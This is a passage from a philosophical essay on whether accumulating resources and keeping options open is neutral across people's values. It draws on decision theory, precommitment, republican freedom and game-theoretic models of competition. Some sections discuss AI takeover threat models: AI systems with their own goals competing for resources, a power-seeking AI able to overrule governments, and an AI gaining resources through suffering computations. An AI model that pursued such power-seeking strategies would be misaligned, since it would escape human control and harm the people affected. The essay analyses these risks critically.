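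For someone who accepts a limit of this kind, the taking itself is a wrong. Returning the property or paying compensation repairs some of the consequences, but someone has still been wronged. The reply that a rival would have taken it anyway is also much weaker here than it was for the asteroid. A neighbour who sees burglars approaching an empty house is not entitled to keep the silver, but may perhaps look after it and give it back. This is trusteeship in the ordinary sense, where the trustee acts for particular people and answers to them. A trust would be neutral towards the claimants' claims if they accepted its terms, but not if the trustee held the silver until humanity had decided who should have it.

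A defender of the usefulness reply may answer that few people hold values of this sort, and that "almost any goal" allows for exceptions. Few people may hold such values about asteroids. On Earth, though, concern for untouched places has been strong enough to produce the US Wilderness Act and the 1991 agreement that protects Antarctica as a natural reserve, and claims to land and respect for property are among the most common moral commitments. Even where few people hold such values, their small number can justify outvoting them, but they still lose. The reply therefore defends a bias towards the majority's values and shouldn't be presented as neutrality.

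### Preserving the Earth and optimising everything else

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, offer a compromise on the largest possible scale. They imagine a genie that can do anything physically possible but can't do its own moral reasoning, so humans must tell it what to aim for. Humans could wish for "radical optimisation", which means rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. The genie might turn a planet into a giant mind, for example. But humans are probably not the best possible arrangement of matter by most moral standards, so the genie might replace them too.

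Baum and Owe propose preserving the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and optimising the rest of the accessible cosmos. Both sides then seem to get nearly everything they want. The Milky Way is one of at least a hundred billion galaxies, so even if the genie preserved all of it, the optimisers would probably still have almost all of the cosmos. They also hope the compromise would reduce the danger of a war over what to do with such technology. Baum published a version of the proposal in the journal *Futures* in 2026.

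This is an impressive settlement between people who want to keep humanity and people who want to replace it with something better, but it overrides anyone who wants to preserve the cosmos itself. Baum and Owe reject that last view because they think natural processes on other worlds are probably less valuable than what those worlds could be turned into. They find it almost unthinkable that turning the Earth into a dead planet would be good, and conclude from this that making dead planets like Earth clearly would be.

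Plenty of people will agree with them, but the compromise is ruinous for someone with Sullivan's values. If preserving one galaxy in a hundred billion leaves the optimisers with nearly everything they want, it also saves almost nothing of what the preservers care about. The compromise also disappoints people who hope that life from Earth will spread across the galaxies in something like its present form.

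Baum and Owe suggest several variations. One adds preserves, modelled on national parks, around any other inhabited or specially valuable places, so that expansion into space doesn't repeat the treatment of Indigenous peoples on Earth. They call this "Indigenous Cosmic Cheese", because the preserves are like the holes in a Swiss cheese. It does make a concession to prior claims, but it protects only places that the optimisers recognise as valuable before they reach them. Another variation divides the cosmos into slices and optimises each for a different set of values, so that humanity needn't agree on one set. The slices need not be equal, and someone who objects to the whole enterprise would gain nothing from a slice.

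They also see an advantage in a fair procedure, since a true compromise would not force any party to accept something it objects to. They acknowledge that most of those affected by the decision could not take part, including everyone yet to exist and any inhabitants of other worlds. The best available substitute might be for someone to speak on their behalf. They leave open whether humanity should postpone the whole decision. If it did, the preservers would at least keep the cosmos for the time being, which is more than the compromise gives them, but they would lose that advantage if humanity began converting other worlds into useful materials while it decided.

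### Preventing suffering

People who prioritise preventing suffering have many uses for resources, so their values are not an exception to the claim that resources help almost any goal. They worry about what other people will do with those resources, because a civilisation that can create ten times as much happiness can probably also create ten times as much misery.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a civilisation produces 10 units of happiness and a 10 per cent chance that it produces 10 units of suffering. If the two matter equally, its expected value is 8. If suffering matters 20 times as much, the expected value is −11. Making the civilisation ten times as capable, with the same odds, changes these figures to 80 and −110. At these odds, more capability makes the prospect worse in the view of anyone who counts suffering as more than nine times as important as happiness. For someone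 who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, more capability makes the prospect worse unless happiness is certain. A cautious person, who gives extra weight to the worst possible outcomes when choosing under risk, could reach a similar view. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* defends decision theories of that kind and argues that they don't always support efforts to protect the long-term future.

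Advocates of option preservation can answer that later generations will know more and can decide not to expand into space if doing so would spread suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, find this answer fairly weak. To make a better decision than people could make today, later generations would need good enough values, an accurate idea of what expansion would be like, and the will to act on moral reasons against strong economic pressure. They would also need enough coordination to stop every group from setting out. Generations that met all these conditions would probably have expanded in a fairly humane way anyway. Most of the expected harm is in futures where careless or malicious decision-makers are in charge, and they won't use the option to stop.

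Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with invented numbers for the value of expanding into space, where not expanding is worth 0. The rows are two moral views that people might hold after careful reflection.

| View after reflection | Indifferent decision-makers | Good decision-makers who can't stop | Good decision-makers who can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm comes first | −100 | −10 | 0 |
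| Good and harm both count | −5 | 100 | 100 |

They give each view, and each kind of decision-maker, an even chance. If these chances are independent, the average is −3.75 when good decision-makers can't stop and −1.25 when they can, so the option to stop is worth 2.5. If indifferent decision-makers also stopped whenever expansion was harmful, the average would be 25. Nearly all the potential benefit of being able to stop is therefore in cases where nobody would stop. In a separate model, where the value of the future probably lies between −0.9 and 0.9, they put the option value at 0.07.

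*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects similar arguments from other writers. Lukas Gloor says that leaving the question to later generations ensures that people act on a morality focused on preventing harm "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". Anthony DiGiovanni adds that if settlers leave before humanity has finished reflecting, the distances between their civilisations could make later coordination very difficult. The post recommends putting some effort into improving the future that humanity will have if it survives. It does not conclude that anyone should consider making extinction more likely.

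Gloor concedes that option value still has some weight, since even careful successors would have some risks left to reduce and might make discoveries that change which risks seem most important. A reader of the post fairly objected that its title could be taken as a criticism of keeping options open in general, when the argument concerns preventing extinction. Advocates of option preservation who work on better judgment, better values and wider cooperation are trying to make careless decision-makers less likely, which is what the critics want. The critics' argument applies much more strongly to building up resources and capability before it is clear who will control them.

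Brauner and Grosse-Holz are optimistic overall. They argue that powerful people in the future are far more likely to want things that we value, or don't mind, than to want exactly what we find terrible. But much suffering is a side effect of pursuing something else. They point out that people developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. They also projected today's world, with its humans, farm animals and wild animals, into space. The result was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons and negative when they used the square root of that number, so whether expansion looks good can depend on a technical choice that few people have an opinion about.

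Optimism about human values would not satisfy everyone even if it were correct. Another commenter on the post feared that thoughtful humans might still endorse harsh retribution, or accept a risk of enormous suffering for the sake of enormous benefits. The commenter wrote that the argument works best when the options being kept open are one's own. Humanity may keep all its options and use them in ways that people who care most about suffering would strongly oppose.

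Brauner and Grosse-Holz also point out that space may not stay empty if humanity leaves it alone. Another species might evolve on Earth, or extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might expand instead. They imagine Ana, who expects human expansion to do more harm than good. If Ana thinks the alternatives would be even worse, she should be less opposed to humanity's survival. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the alternatives to be worse because our considered values probably depend partly on human biology and culture. This gives people with human values a reason to prefer a human future, and Ana may well accept it, but it is explicitly a preference for one set of values over others.

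## Values that need fewer powers or fewer options

A society's growing richer could set back some values even if no forest is felled and no one's land is taken, because some people think a good life is one lived without great wealth, or without certain powers or choices. Rawls's answer in *A Theory of Justice* is that such people can refuse, since those who don't want more primary goods are "not compelled to accept more if they do not wish to". This assumes what economists call free disposal, which means that anyone who has too much of something can get rid of the excess without losing anything else.

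If free disposal always held, extra resources and options could never make anyone worse off. It often does hold for money, since a person who inherits a fortune and wants to live simply can give it to a hospital. Options are harder to get rid of. Someone who owns a television and never switches it on still has to decline to use it each day, whereas taking it to the tip removes the option. Some people need the option removed, but Rawls doesn't distinguish between declining and removing in his remark.

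### When a longer menu is worse

Economists study this by treating a set of options as a menu, from which somebody will later choose one item. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumes that a menu is at least as good as any shorter menu it contains. A menu can also be better than each of its parts. The school-leaver, who expects to learn which career is right before choosing, is better off with both open than with either alone. With one further condition, people who rank menus like this behave as if they were unsure what they will want, and as if they valued a menu A by

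value of A = Σ max u(a, s)

The sum is over the tastes s the person might turn out to have, and u(a, s) is the worth of item a to someone with taste s, weighted by how likely that taste is. Adding an item can't lower any of the maxima, because the person can ignore it. This is free disposal in mathematical form, and advocates of option preservation assume something like it about humanity.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, replace Kreps's assumption with a different one called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the two combined rank somewhere between them:

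A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

So adding the items on B to A may make it worse, which Kreps rules out, but can't make it better, which Kreps allows. Together with standard assumptions about choice under risk, this leads to a different formula:

value of A = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Here u is an item's value to someone who has committed to it in advance, and v is how tempting the item is at the moment of choosing. Both maxima are over the items on the menu. The diner picks the item with the highest u + v, and loses utility equal to the v of the most tempting item minus the v of the chosen one.

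Gul and Pesendorfer describe a diner who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but knows that she will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. Suppose the vegetarian meal is worth 10 and has a pull of 1, and the hamburger is worth 4. A menu with only the hamburger is worth 4.

| Pull of the hamburger | Vegetarian meal only | Both on the menu | What the diner eats if both are there |
|---|---|---|---|
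| 1 | 10 | 10 | Vegetarian meal |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | Vegetarian meal |
| 9 | 10 | 4 | Hamburger |

In the middle row, the diner exercises free disposal, as Rawls recommends, by leaving the hamburger alone, but is still 4 points worse off than if it had never been on the menu. In the bottom row, the diner gives in and eats it. The diner can get the full 10 points only by going to a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

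The diner might also be unsure which meal is better, just as humanity is unsure about its values. A menu with both can then be better than either meal alone, as in Kreps's model. Suppose there is a chance p that a doctor will phone before lunch and recommend the hamburger, which would make it worth 10 and the vegetarian meal 4. With a pull of 5, committing to the vegetarian meal is worth 10 − 6p. Keeping both is worth 6 + 4p, because if the doctor phones, the most tempting meal is also the best one and there is nothing to resist. Keeping both is therefore better only if the chance of a call is above 40 per cent. Without temptation, any chance of a call would be enough. People can therefore want to keep a dangerous power out of reach without being certain that it's bad, if they think the burden of resisting it outweighs the value of being able to change their minds.

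Set betweenness has exceptions, which Gul and Pesendorfer mention and set aside. Temptations might add up, so that a combined menu is worse than either of its parts. A monk might be able to resist comfort or fame alone, but not both together.

Whether losing the hamburger is good for the diner depends on whether the craving is a temptation or a change in preferences. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner's preferences don't change between morning and lunch, so removing a temptation is a clear improvement. Older models, beginning with the economist Robert Strotz's in 1955, treat the morning diner and the lunchtime diner as having different preferences, so removing the hamburger helps one at the expense of the other. A society faces the same ambiguity over a much longer period. If later generations want a power that earlier ones feared, they may have given in to temptation or they may have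 learned something, and the case for preserving options relies on the second possibility being common.

### Binding oneself in advance

Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto their rocks, so he plugged his crew's ears with wax and had them tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of precommitment, which means deliberately taking an option away from one's future self. The economist Thomas Schelling gave everyday examples in his 1982 Tanner Lecture, *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, such as keeping no liquor, sleeping pills or guns in the house, and leaving money at home to avoid a shopping binge.

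People sometimes avoid information for the same reason. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar found letters that would have revealed which Romans had favoured his rival Pompey, and burned them to avoid the risk of becoming angry. Caesar evidently doubted that he could ignore what he learned, as an agent in Tarsney's model always can.

Defenders of the usefulness reply have a good answer to these examples, which is that the power to bind oneself is itself an option, and resources often provide it. Ulysses needed a mast, rope and a loyal crew to bind himself. Likewise, a diner who can choose between a vegetarian restaurant and one that serves both meals is as well off as a diner whose town has only the vegetarian one, provided that the first diner chooses in the morning, before getting hungry. Lecture slides from Columbia University stress that the model assumes people feel temptation when choosing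 from a menu but not when choosing between menus. The answer fails for someone who is already hungry while looking for a restaurant.

People who want to bind themselves also need a way to enforce the commitment, and Schelling pointed out that the law seldom provides one. A legally binding promise must be to somebody else. A guest at a weight-loss camp can't authorise the managers to stop them leaving. The two sides can agree that the managers will get no fee if the guest leaves early, but the managers can't bar the door to protect their fee. Similarly, Dr Jekyll may ask someone to lock him up, but they have to release him when he asks to leave as Mr Hyde. Joining the army can force someone to learn discipline, but only because the army has its own interest in enforcing the contract.

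It is also often unclear which self deserves the help. Schelling's hardest case is Captain Ahab, who needs someone to burn his leg with a hot iron to save his life, and who begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought the case was easy, because he would thank whoever held him down. He later decided that he couldn't tell whether the life was worth the pain, and that he was siding with the Ahab who wanted to live. He noticed the same partiality in his views about people who can't get out of bed: "I write only when I am awake." Elster proposed siding with whichever self plans ahead to restrain the other. This rule suits dieters, but it favours careful planners over people who value spontaneity.

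Better laws couldn't remove the deepest difficulty, which Schelling called a paradox. Full freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself, but nobody can have both the option to make an unbreakable promise and the option to back out of it later. No set of rules can therefore preserve every option, and whoever writes the rules has to choose between these two. The law mostly keeps the option to back out, and so does a policy of preserving humanity's options.

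### Vows of poverty

That choice matters most to people whose aim is the commitment itself. A friar who vows to live in poverty but keeps his savings in a bank in case he changes his mind hasn't done what he set out to do, which was to give up the prospect of being rich as well as the money. As Schelling observed, a vow has no legal standing, though religious orders support vows of penury, celibacy and abstinence with moral and sometimes coercive pressure.

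Wealth is not always an obstacle to people who want to live on very little, and may even help them. Francis of Assisi was the son of a prosperous cloth merchant, and his renunciation meant more because he had an inheritance to give up. A richer society would also give people more to renounce, and those who want to live on very little can usually give the rest away.

But giving something away requires somebody to take it, as Francis's followers discovered. The Franciscans wanted to own nothing, even as an order, yet they needed buildings, books and food. Thirteenth-century popes solved the problem by owning these things and letting the friars use them. In 1322 Pope John XXII decided that this arrangement was a fiction and gave up the papacy's title to most of the goods, which made the friars owners against their will. Each friar could still live simply, but the order could no longer be the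 propertyless one that many of its members believed Francis had founded.

### Options that change what other people do

The friars' difficulty came from someone else's decision, as do the difficulties in many of the best examples of unwelcome options. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin collected several in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988). Stanners (2017), in a doctoral thesis on assisted dying, divides Dworkin's cases into seven kinds of harm and adds two from the philosopher David Velleman. Free disposal works much better against some of these harms than others.

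| New option | Harm to someone who doesn't want it | Does declining help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ninety more kinds of shirt | Comparing them takes time and effort | Mostly, since one can ignore them |
| A bank teller learns the combination to the safe | Robbers can threaten the teller into opening it | No |
| Duels become a normal way to settle a feud | Other people expect a duel | Only for people who can bear the disapproval |
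| Blood banks start paying donors | A gift now means turning down a fee | No |
| A dinner invitation arrives | Staying at home now needs an excuse | No, because having to decline is the harm |

The clearest case is a bank teller who doesn't want to open the safe for robbers but is able to. That ability gives robbers a reason to threaten the teller. The teller can't get rid of it by choosing to forget the combination, but the bank can change the combination or fit a time lock.

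Blood donation is more open to dispute. Stanners quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's view that once blood is for sale, giving it loses most of its significance, because the gift is no longer necessary. Stanners replies, correctly, that people can still give selflessly. But a donor might value giving strangers something that money couldn't have bought them, and even a selfless donor can't do that once blood is for sale.

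Stith (2011) describes a harsher effect, in which a power that frees one person from a misfortune can make others who don't use it responsible for theirs. If people could legally sell a kidney, friends and relatives might blame a poor person who refused for being poor. Even if the refusal was wise, that person would lose sympathy they could have counted on when the sale was illegal.

Defenders of more choice can cite a 2010 review by the psychologist Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues. They reviewed 50 experiments on whether having many options makes people choose badly or feel worse, and found an average effect close to zero. So the difficulty of choosing among many products is probably no reason for a society to stay poor. But those experiments gave people more things to choose between, and they provide little evidence about options that attract threats, create expectations or change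 what a gift means.

### Powers that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds in *Republicanism* (1997) that a power can take away other people's freedom even if its holder never uses it. On this account, people are free insofar as nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody can interfere with their choices at will. A slave whose kindly master never interferes can do as they please only while the master's good mood lasts, so they have reason to watch and flatter the master. Other philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it or that people have to humour the holder.

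Suppose a company or an AI system acquires enough resources to overrule every government but is certain never to do so. On Carter and Kramer's view, people would be about as free as before if nobody felt any need to please it. On Pettit's view, they would all now have a master. Promising restraint wouldn't solve this, because the holder would still have the power, so it would have to give that power up.

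For Pettit, a government need not dominate anyone if courts, voters and a free press can stop it, so a republican could support gathering resources under similar checks. But a check works only if somebody is strong enough to enforce it, and an agent with near-absolute power could ignore every check. This is a serious problem for plans that rely on a single, very well-intentioned agent to hold such power.

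A related worry concerns what total control does to the people who have it. In an essay in the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares the fear that AI could escape human control, but is uneasy about responding to it by wanting everything under one's own control. He discusses the writer Scott Alexander's hope of installing "a Gardener over the entire universe" who would protect human values from being worn down by competition. Alexander conceded that perfect coordination from above risks producing a Stalin.

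Carlsmith lists people who learned to want less control after trying to fix a partner, plan an economy, design a perfect city or alter an ecosystem. He also gives the usual reply, that such projects fail because people know too little and have too little power, and that far better technology might fix both. This could be right about an economy, since most people want an economy for its results. It is less convincing about a partner, because someone who could precisely adjust a partner's feelings would no longer have a partner who loved them independently. Deciding not to use the power wouldn't fully restore that independence, because the partner's feelings would still depend on that person's permission to stay as they were.

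Carlsmith also discusses a simple view on which every intelligent agent seeks power and agents differ only in their values. He finds it odd that people who hold this view can criticise a power-seeking AI only for wanting the wrong things, not for seeking power. Many people are more suspicious of power than that, which Carlsmith attributes partly to the history of oppression and partly to humans often wanting power for its own sake. Treating power as a neutral tool conflicts with traditions that grew out of this suspicion, such as pluralism and checks and balances, which he thinks are hard to appreciate on the simple view.

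He also distinguishes being willing to accept power that has no downsides, ethical or otherwise, from actively trying to become a dictator. The usefulness of resources supports accepting such power much better than it supports trying to become a dictator. But someone who wants a partner they can't adjust has reason to turn down that power even if it has no other downsides.

### What a dissenter cannot give away

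People can usually dispose of their own wealth, but not of what everyone else has. Dworkin used this point against Rawls. As Green (2012) explains in *Dworkin on choice*, most people don't want the most extensive liberty for everyone because, for example, they would like to stop others from polluting. Rawls could answer that nobody has to use a liberty they dislike, but if I object to everybody having the liberty to pollute, leaving my own unused doesn't take it away from others.

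Another of Dworkin's examples is a society that values military service but lets some people buy their way out, as men could for $300 during part of the American Civil War. According to Stanners, Dworkin thinks it matters morally that a man has this choice "whether or not he intends to make use of it". A rich man who serves anyway has behaved well, but his poorer neighbours know that he chose to serve, and they have no such choice.

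Giving up one's own resources can even make matters worse. Suppose people who believe in simple living hold 20 of a society's 100 units of resources and want to live on 5. If they give the other 15 to their neighbours, their share falls from 20 per cent to 5. If they destroy the 15 units, it falls to about 6 per cent. Neither drop matters to people who only want to live simply themselves. But if they believe the whole society should live more simply, they have given up most of their influence over whether it does, so disposal leaves them worse off by the unchanged-shares test.

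A community can sometimes limit its options in ways an individual can't. Amish congregations decide together which technologies their members may own, so nobody has to keep up a simple life among neighbours who all have cars. They depend on the tolerance of the society around them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. But a community that gives up options also removes them for members who never agreed to it. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the children might want a different life and the court hadn't heard from most of them.

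Some powers are too large for a community to escape. No Amish congregation can get rid of the country's nuclear weapons, or of an AI system that could watch everybody in it. A state can give up such powers, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six nuclear weapons around 1990, but its engineers still knew how to build them. MacAskill lists scientific knowledge and technological capability among societal primary goods, and they are probably the hardest of those he lists to give up.

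A defender can repeat the answer about Ulysses, since a more capable humanity would have better means of binding itself, including treaties, constitutions and AI systems that enforce them. This would help people who fear that a later government will misuse a power. It would help a dissenter much less, because only those who control a society can bind it, and those with the most power to give up would have to agree. An enforcer strong enough to hold everyone to a vow would also have the sort of power that Pettit objects to, unless people could still restrain it.

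A permanent vow would also conflict with option preservation, whose advocates particularly fear commitments that nobody can undo. They could more easily accept a ban that lapses after fifty years unless people renew it. Such a ban would suit people who worry about acting too soon, but not people who want the power gone for good.

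## Models of competition between values

Most people have nothing against wealth or power in themselves, but a policy of gathering resources first could still leave their values with less influence if people with other values gather faster. The usefulness of resources for almost any goal doesn't rule this out, because resources can be useful for every value even when the holders of one value get nearly all of them. One possible answer, from research on AI safety, is that if holders of any value can copy whatever works for everyone else, nobody should pull ahead, and each value should keep its share until people have decided what they want.

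### Copying what works

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considered a world where AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of resources and people control the other 99 per cent. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous one that gains them as much flexible influence. The term comes from game theory, where "stealing" a strategy means using one that a rival could have used, without necessarily seeing the rival use it.

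Christiano took the supporting argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. In her *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, players each choose an action and then divide a fixed total according to everybody's actions and some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric, which means a player's share depends on what they do and not on who they are.

Suppose there are 100 players, one of them an AI system, and the other 99 know its strategy and can each follow it independently. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each can expect 1 per cent of the total, and the 99 can expect 99 per cent between them. More generally, by Taylor's theorem, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

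For a large majority, that is close to what the unchanged-shares test requires. It also doesn't depend on anyone knowing their ultimate aims, so it appeals to people who want to choose values later.

### What symmetry leaves open

Taylor also proved that minorities get no such guarantee. In her example, each player names a whole number from 1 to k, and those who name the most popular number share the total equally. A bloc of 51 players out of 100 can agree to name the same randomly chosen number. If k is 1,000, each outsider has a one in a thousand chance of matching it, and the 49 outsiders together can expect less than 0.1% of the total, even though they had the same options as the bloc's members.

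Readers of Taylor's post found symmetric games in which even a majority can end up with less than it started with. In a simple one, five players start with $4 each and choose red or blue, then everybody in the larger group pays $1 to everybody in the smaller one. Two players who agree to choose different colours always gain money. The other three can do the same with two of their members, but that leaves one player unpaired, and together the three can keep at most $11 of their original $12.

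A race to settle the universe could be as lopsided as the game with numbers. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines two groups in the same civilisation and assumes that neither can take resources the other has claimed. If each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources can send probes to all the same places, use its surplus to make them faster, and claim all of the new territory, even if it starts with only 51 per cent of resources. The smaller group could concentrate on a few destinations, but the larger one can do the same. The smaller group has a better chance if it launches in secret, or if dust in space limits how fast any probe can safely go, since extra resources can't make a probe safe above that speed.

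Both groups in Sandberg's race use the same methods, as they would if copying had succeeded, yet their shares still change. Copying preserves shares only if each group's gains are proportional to its size.

Taylor also raised the practical difficulty that the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, such as location. A landlocked country, for example, can't simply adopt a port's trade policy. It has to find the equivalent for its own position, and Taylor thought it unclear how to do that in general.

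### What copying costs

Some people may be able to copy their rivals but decide not to. Lukas Finnveden, in a comment on Christiano's post, sorted most of the failures Christiano had listed into three groups. First, influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others, for example because people can coordinate more easily around simple goals. Second, competitors aren't always dividing a fixed total, which gives an advantage to those who make threats or leave others to provide common safety. Third, people want many things besides influence over the future.

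People who use resources for things other than gaining future influence can lose influence to those who don't. Suppose the holders of 1 per cent of resources invest everything in future influence, while the holders of the other 99 per cent invest a tenth of theirs and spend the rest on their lives. The investments are then 1 and 9.9, so the small group ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence, nine times its original share. This happens because the majority chose to spend most of their resources on other things, not because anyone cheated or failed to copy a good idea.

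Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for whoever cares most about the long run, after which shares should hold steady. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be very serious. If people later decided on reflection that they should have given the long run more weight, they would already have lost much of the future.

A lasting difference in growth rates does more damage. Suppose two values start with equal resources, and one's resources grow at 4 per cent a year while the other's grow at 5. After a century, the first has about 50 times its starting resources and the second about 131 times. The slower value's share has fallen from a half to about 28 per cent, and after another century it will be 13 per cent. This case fails the unchanged-shares test, but it easily passes the all-gain test if each value's prospects depend only on its own resources.

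Scruples about how to acquire resources could produce a difference like that. People who won't mine an untouched world or take someone else's land have fewer strategies than people who will. Wei Dai suggested an extreme case in which an AI system gains resources most efficiently by running a great many computer processes that suffer. A system might choose such a method because its rivals would refuse to copy it, though Christiano wasn't sure this was possible. Scruples can also help a group gain resources, since people prefer to trade with someone who keeps promises. But a group that keeps promises only while it benefits from doing so gets most of the same advantage.

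The share of people who hold a value can change through persuasion, even if nobody acquires more resources. Suppose that each year 1 per cent of those who hold a subtle value switch to a simpler one, while half of one per cent switch the other way. A third of the population will eventually hold the subtle value, whatever the starting numbers. Advocates of reflection would welcome this if people were switching because the simple value was better, but a value can also spread because it is easier to argue for. People could protect themselves by avoiding manipulative arguments, but this would cut them off from much of the world.

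Wei Dai also questioned how flexible "flexible influence" is. An AI system might use up materials that people need for their goals to get materials that suit its own. People who copied its strategy would discover, once they knew what they wanted, that they had gathered the wrong things. Wei Dai accepted that Christiano's plan mostly avoids this problem, because Christiano meant it as an interim measure, to be replaced within perhaps 1,000 years and before people have access to most of the universe's resources. But the problem remains if accumulation lasts longer. The available tools may also suit some goals better than others, and Hubinger designed his measure of neutrality to detect this.

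### Caution as a handicap

Christiano's list includes recklessness and threats, both of which favour people who mind disaster less. Wei Dai later built a small game to show that copying can fail for this reason even between consequentialists, who judge methods only by their outcomes. At most one of the game's two players, A and B, can win.

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
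| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first, and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same three choices, and pressing gives B the same odds. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

We can solve the game by working backwards from B's turn, when pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. B would therefore press, so A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, 1.8 from pressing and 2 from surrendering. A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. Letting B move first doesn't help A, because B then presses immediately and A can never win.

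A has the same moves as B, but pressing the button risks an outcome that A thinks much worse than defeat. If A thought B's victory worthless, A would press and win 60 per cent of the time. So A loses because it sees some merit in what B would do with the future. An agent that hasn't yet settled its values is in much the same position. Its indecision makes resources very useful to it, but also makes it easier to coerce, because it must allow that a rival's values could be the right ones.

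People disagree about how often real conflicts resemble this game. In the discussion that followed, one defender of strategy-stealing said that people who care mainly about the very long run are competing for a nearly fixed stock of resources, provided that they can make AI systems do what they want. Taylor's model would then be a good approximation, with a few exceptions. Christiano likewise thought recklessness was a minor problem, because causing human extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident. But when Wei Dai pointed out that some people might want extinction, for instance to end suffering, Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage, because they can threaten to destroy everything without losing anything they value, a strategy that nobody who values the future can copy.

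### Waste, and values that only want to grow

In a July 2025 talk, Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive long competition, and distinguished two dangers that writers often confuse. The first is an arms race, in which every side spends heavily but would prefer that none did. The second is a contest that one side wins because of what it values. The sides in an arms race can agree to stop, but an agreement may do little for a side whose values put it at a disadvantage.

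A model that Wei Dai proposed for a different purpose makes the distinction clear. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. They convert some of what they own into effort, a and b, which uses it up, and divide the new galaxy in proportion to effort. A ends up with

(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b)

and B's total has the same form. If both want as much as possible, each does best by spending 0.25, half of what it owns. They split the new galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 each, when a treaty to split it without a contest would have given them 1 each. A quarter of everything has gone, but their shares are unchanged. Both would gladly sign the treaty.

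Now suppose B cares only about getting new territory and puts in all it has. A's best reply is to spend about 0.21, which gets it 29 per cent of the new galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 in total. B gets the other 71 per cent and would therefore reject a treaty for equal shares. A could still offer B 71 per cent in return for peace, and would finish with 0.79 instead of 0.59. So bargaining can prevent the waste, but B still gets the larger share.

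Carlsmith's examples are more extreme because they involve agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible. These agents, which he called "locusts", would refuse even the bargain for peace, because they want to burn through a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. He admitted that the example was slightly unfair, since he had chosen the value that is hardest to bargain with. But nobody has to create such agents deliberately. If valuing growth for its own sake is even a small advantage, competition will tend to make that value more common. Moral constraints and the need to protect fragile human bodies could be disadvantages even against ordinary rivals.

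*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how that selection might operate among settlers in space. The model assumes that settlers' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds" towards other stars. After enough generations, the settlers at the frontier are those who travel outwards at the highest speed they can sustain.

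The settlers then use everything they produce to go faster. If more than one seed from each colony survived on average, some settlers could go faster by accepting fewer survivors, and would pull ahead. So at the very front, only one seed from each colony survives on average to found another colony. Settlers who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks.

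The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit, and in this model they are plentiful. More patient settlers might come later and use them, a possibility Hanson mentions but doesn't analyse in detail. A later wave moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half as much space. Hanson also left out property rights and other coordination between colonies, so he describes what happens without them but doesn't predict that they will be absent.

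A good reply to the bleakest reading of this model is that settlers who want to build happy societies could race as hard as everyone else and start building only when nothing was left to claim. Instructions to build later would add very little to a probe's load. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years. Selection also needs many generations, but Sandberg notes that probes launched directly at distant galaxies would need only a few. Nor can the race go on for ever, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

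This reply works for any value that can be pursued later, but not for people who object to the racing itself or need to think before setting out. Sandberg calculates that over a billion light years, at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by about one part in a billion. A year spent improving engines could easily achieve that, but a year spent reflecting on values would not make the probes any faster.

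### Whether settlers could defend what they hold

Holders of a value that grows slowly might keep their resources if attack is difficult. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence has the advantage in space, and concluded that leaving growth-seeking agents unchecked would lose roughly 20 per cent of the future's value on average. This estimate in effect assumes that all of that value is lost if defence is hard and none if it is easy.

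The argument is that things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever arrives first can protect a place with a small fraction of its resources. Sandberg adds that an owner can credibly threaten to destroy what it holds, which would leave an invader with a loss. That threat works only against invaders who want the resources. Another difficulty, according to the commenter, is that the most efficient large structures may be easy to hit because they can't dodge.

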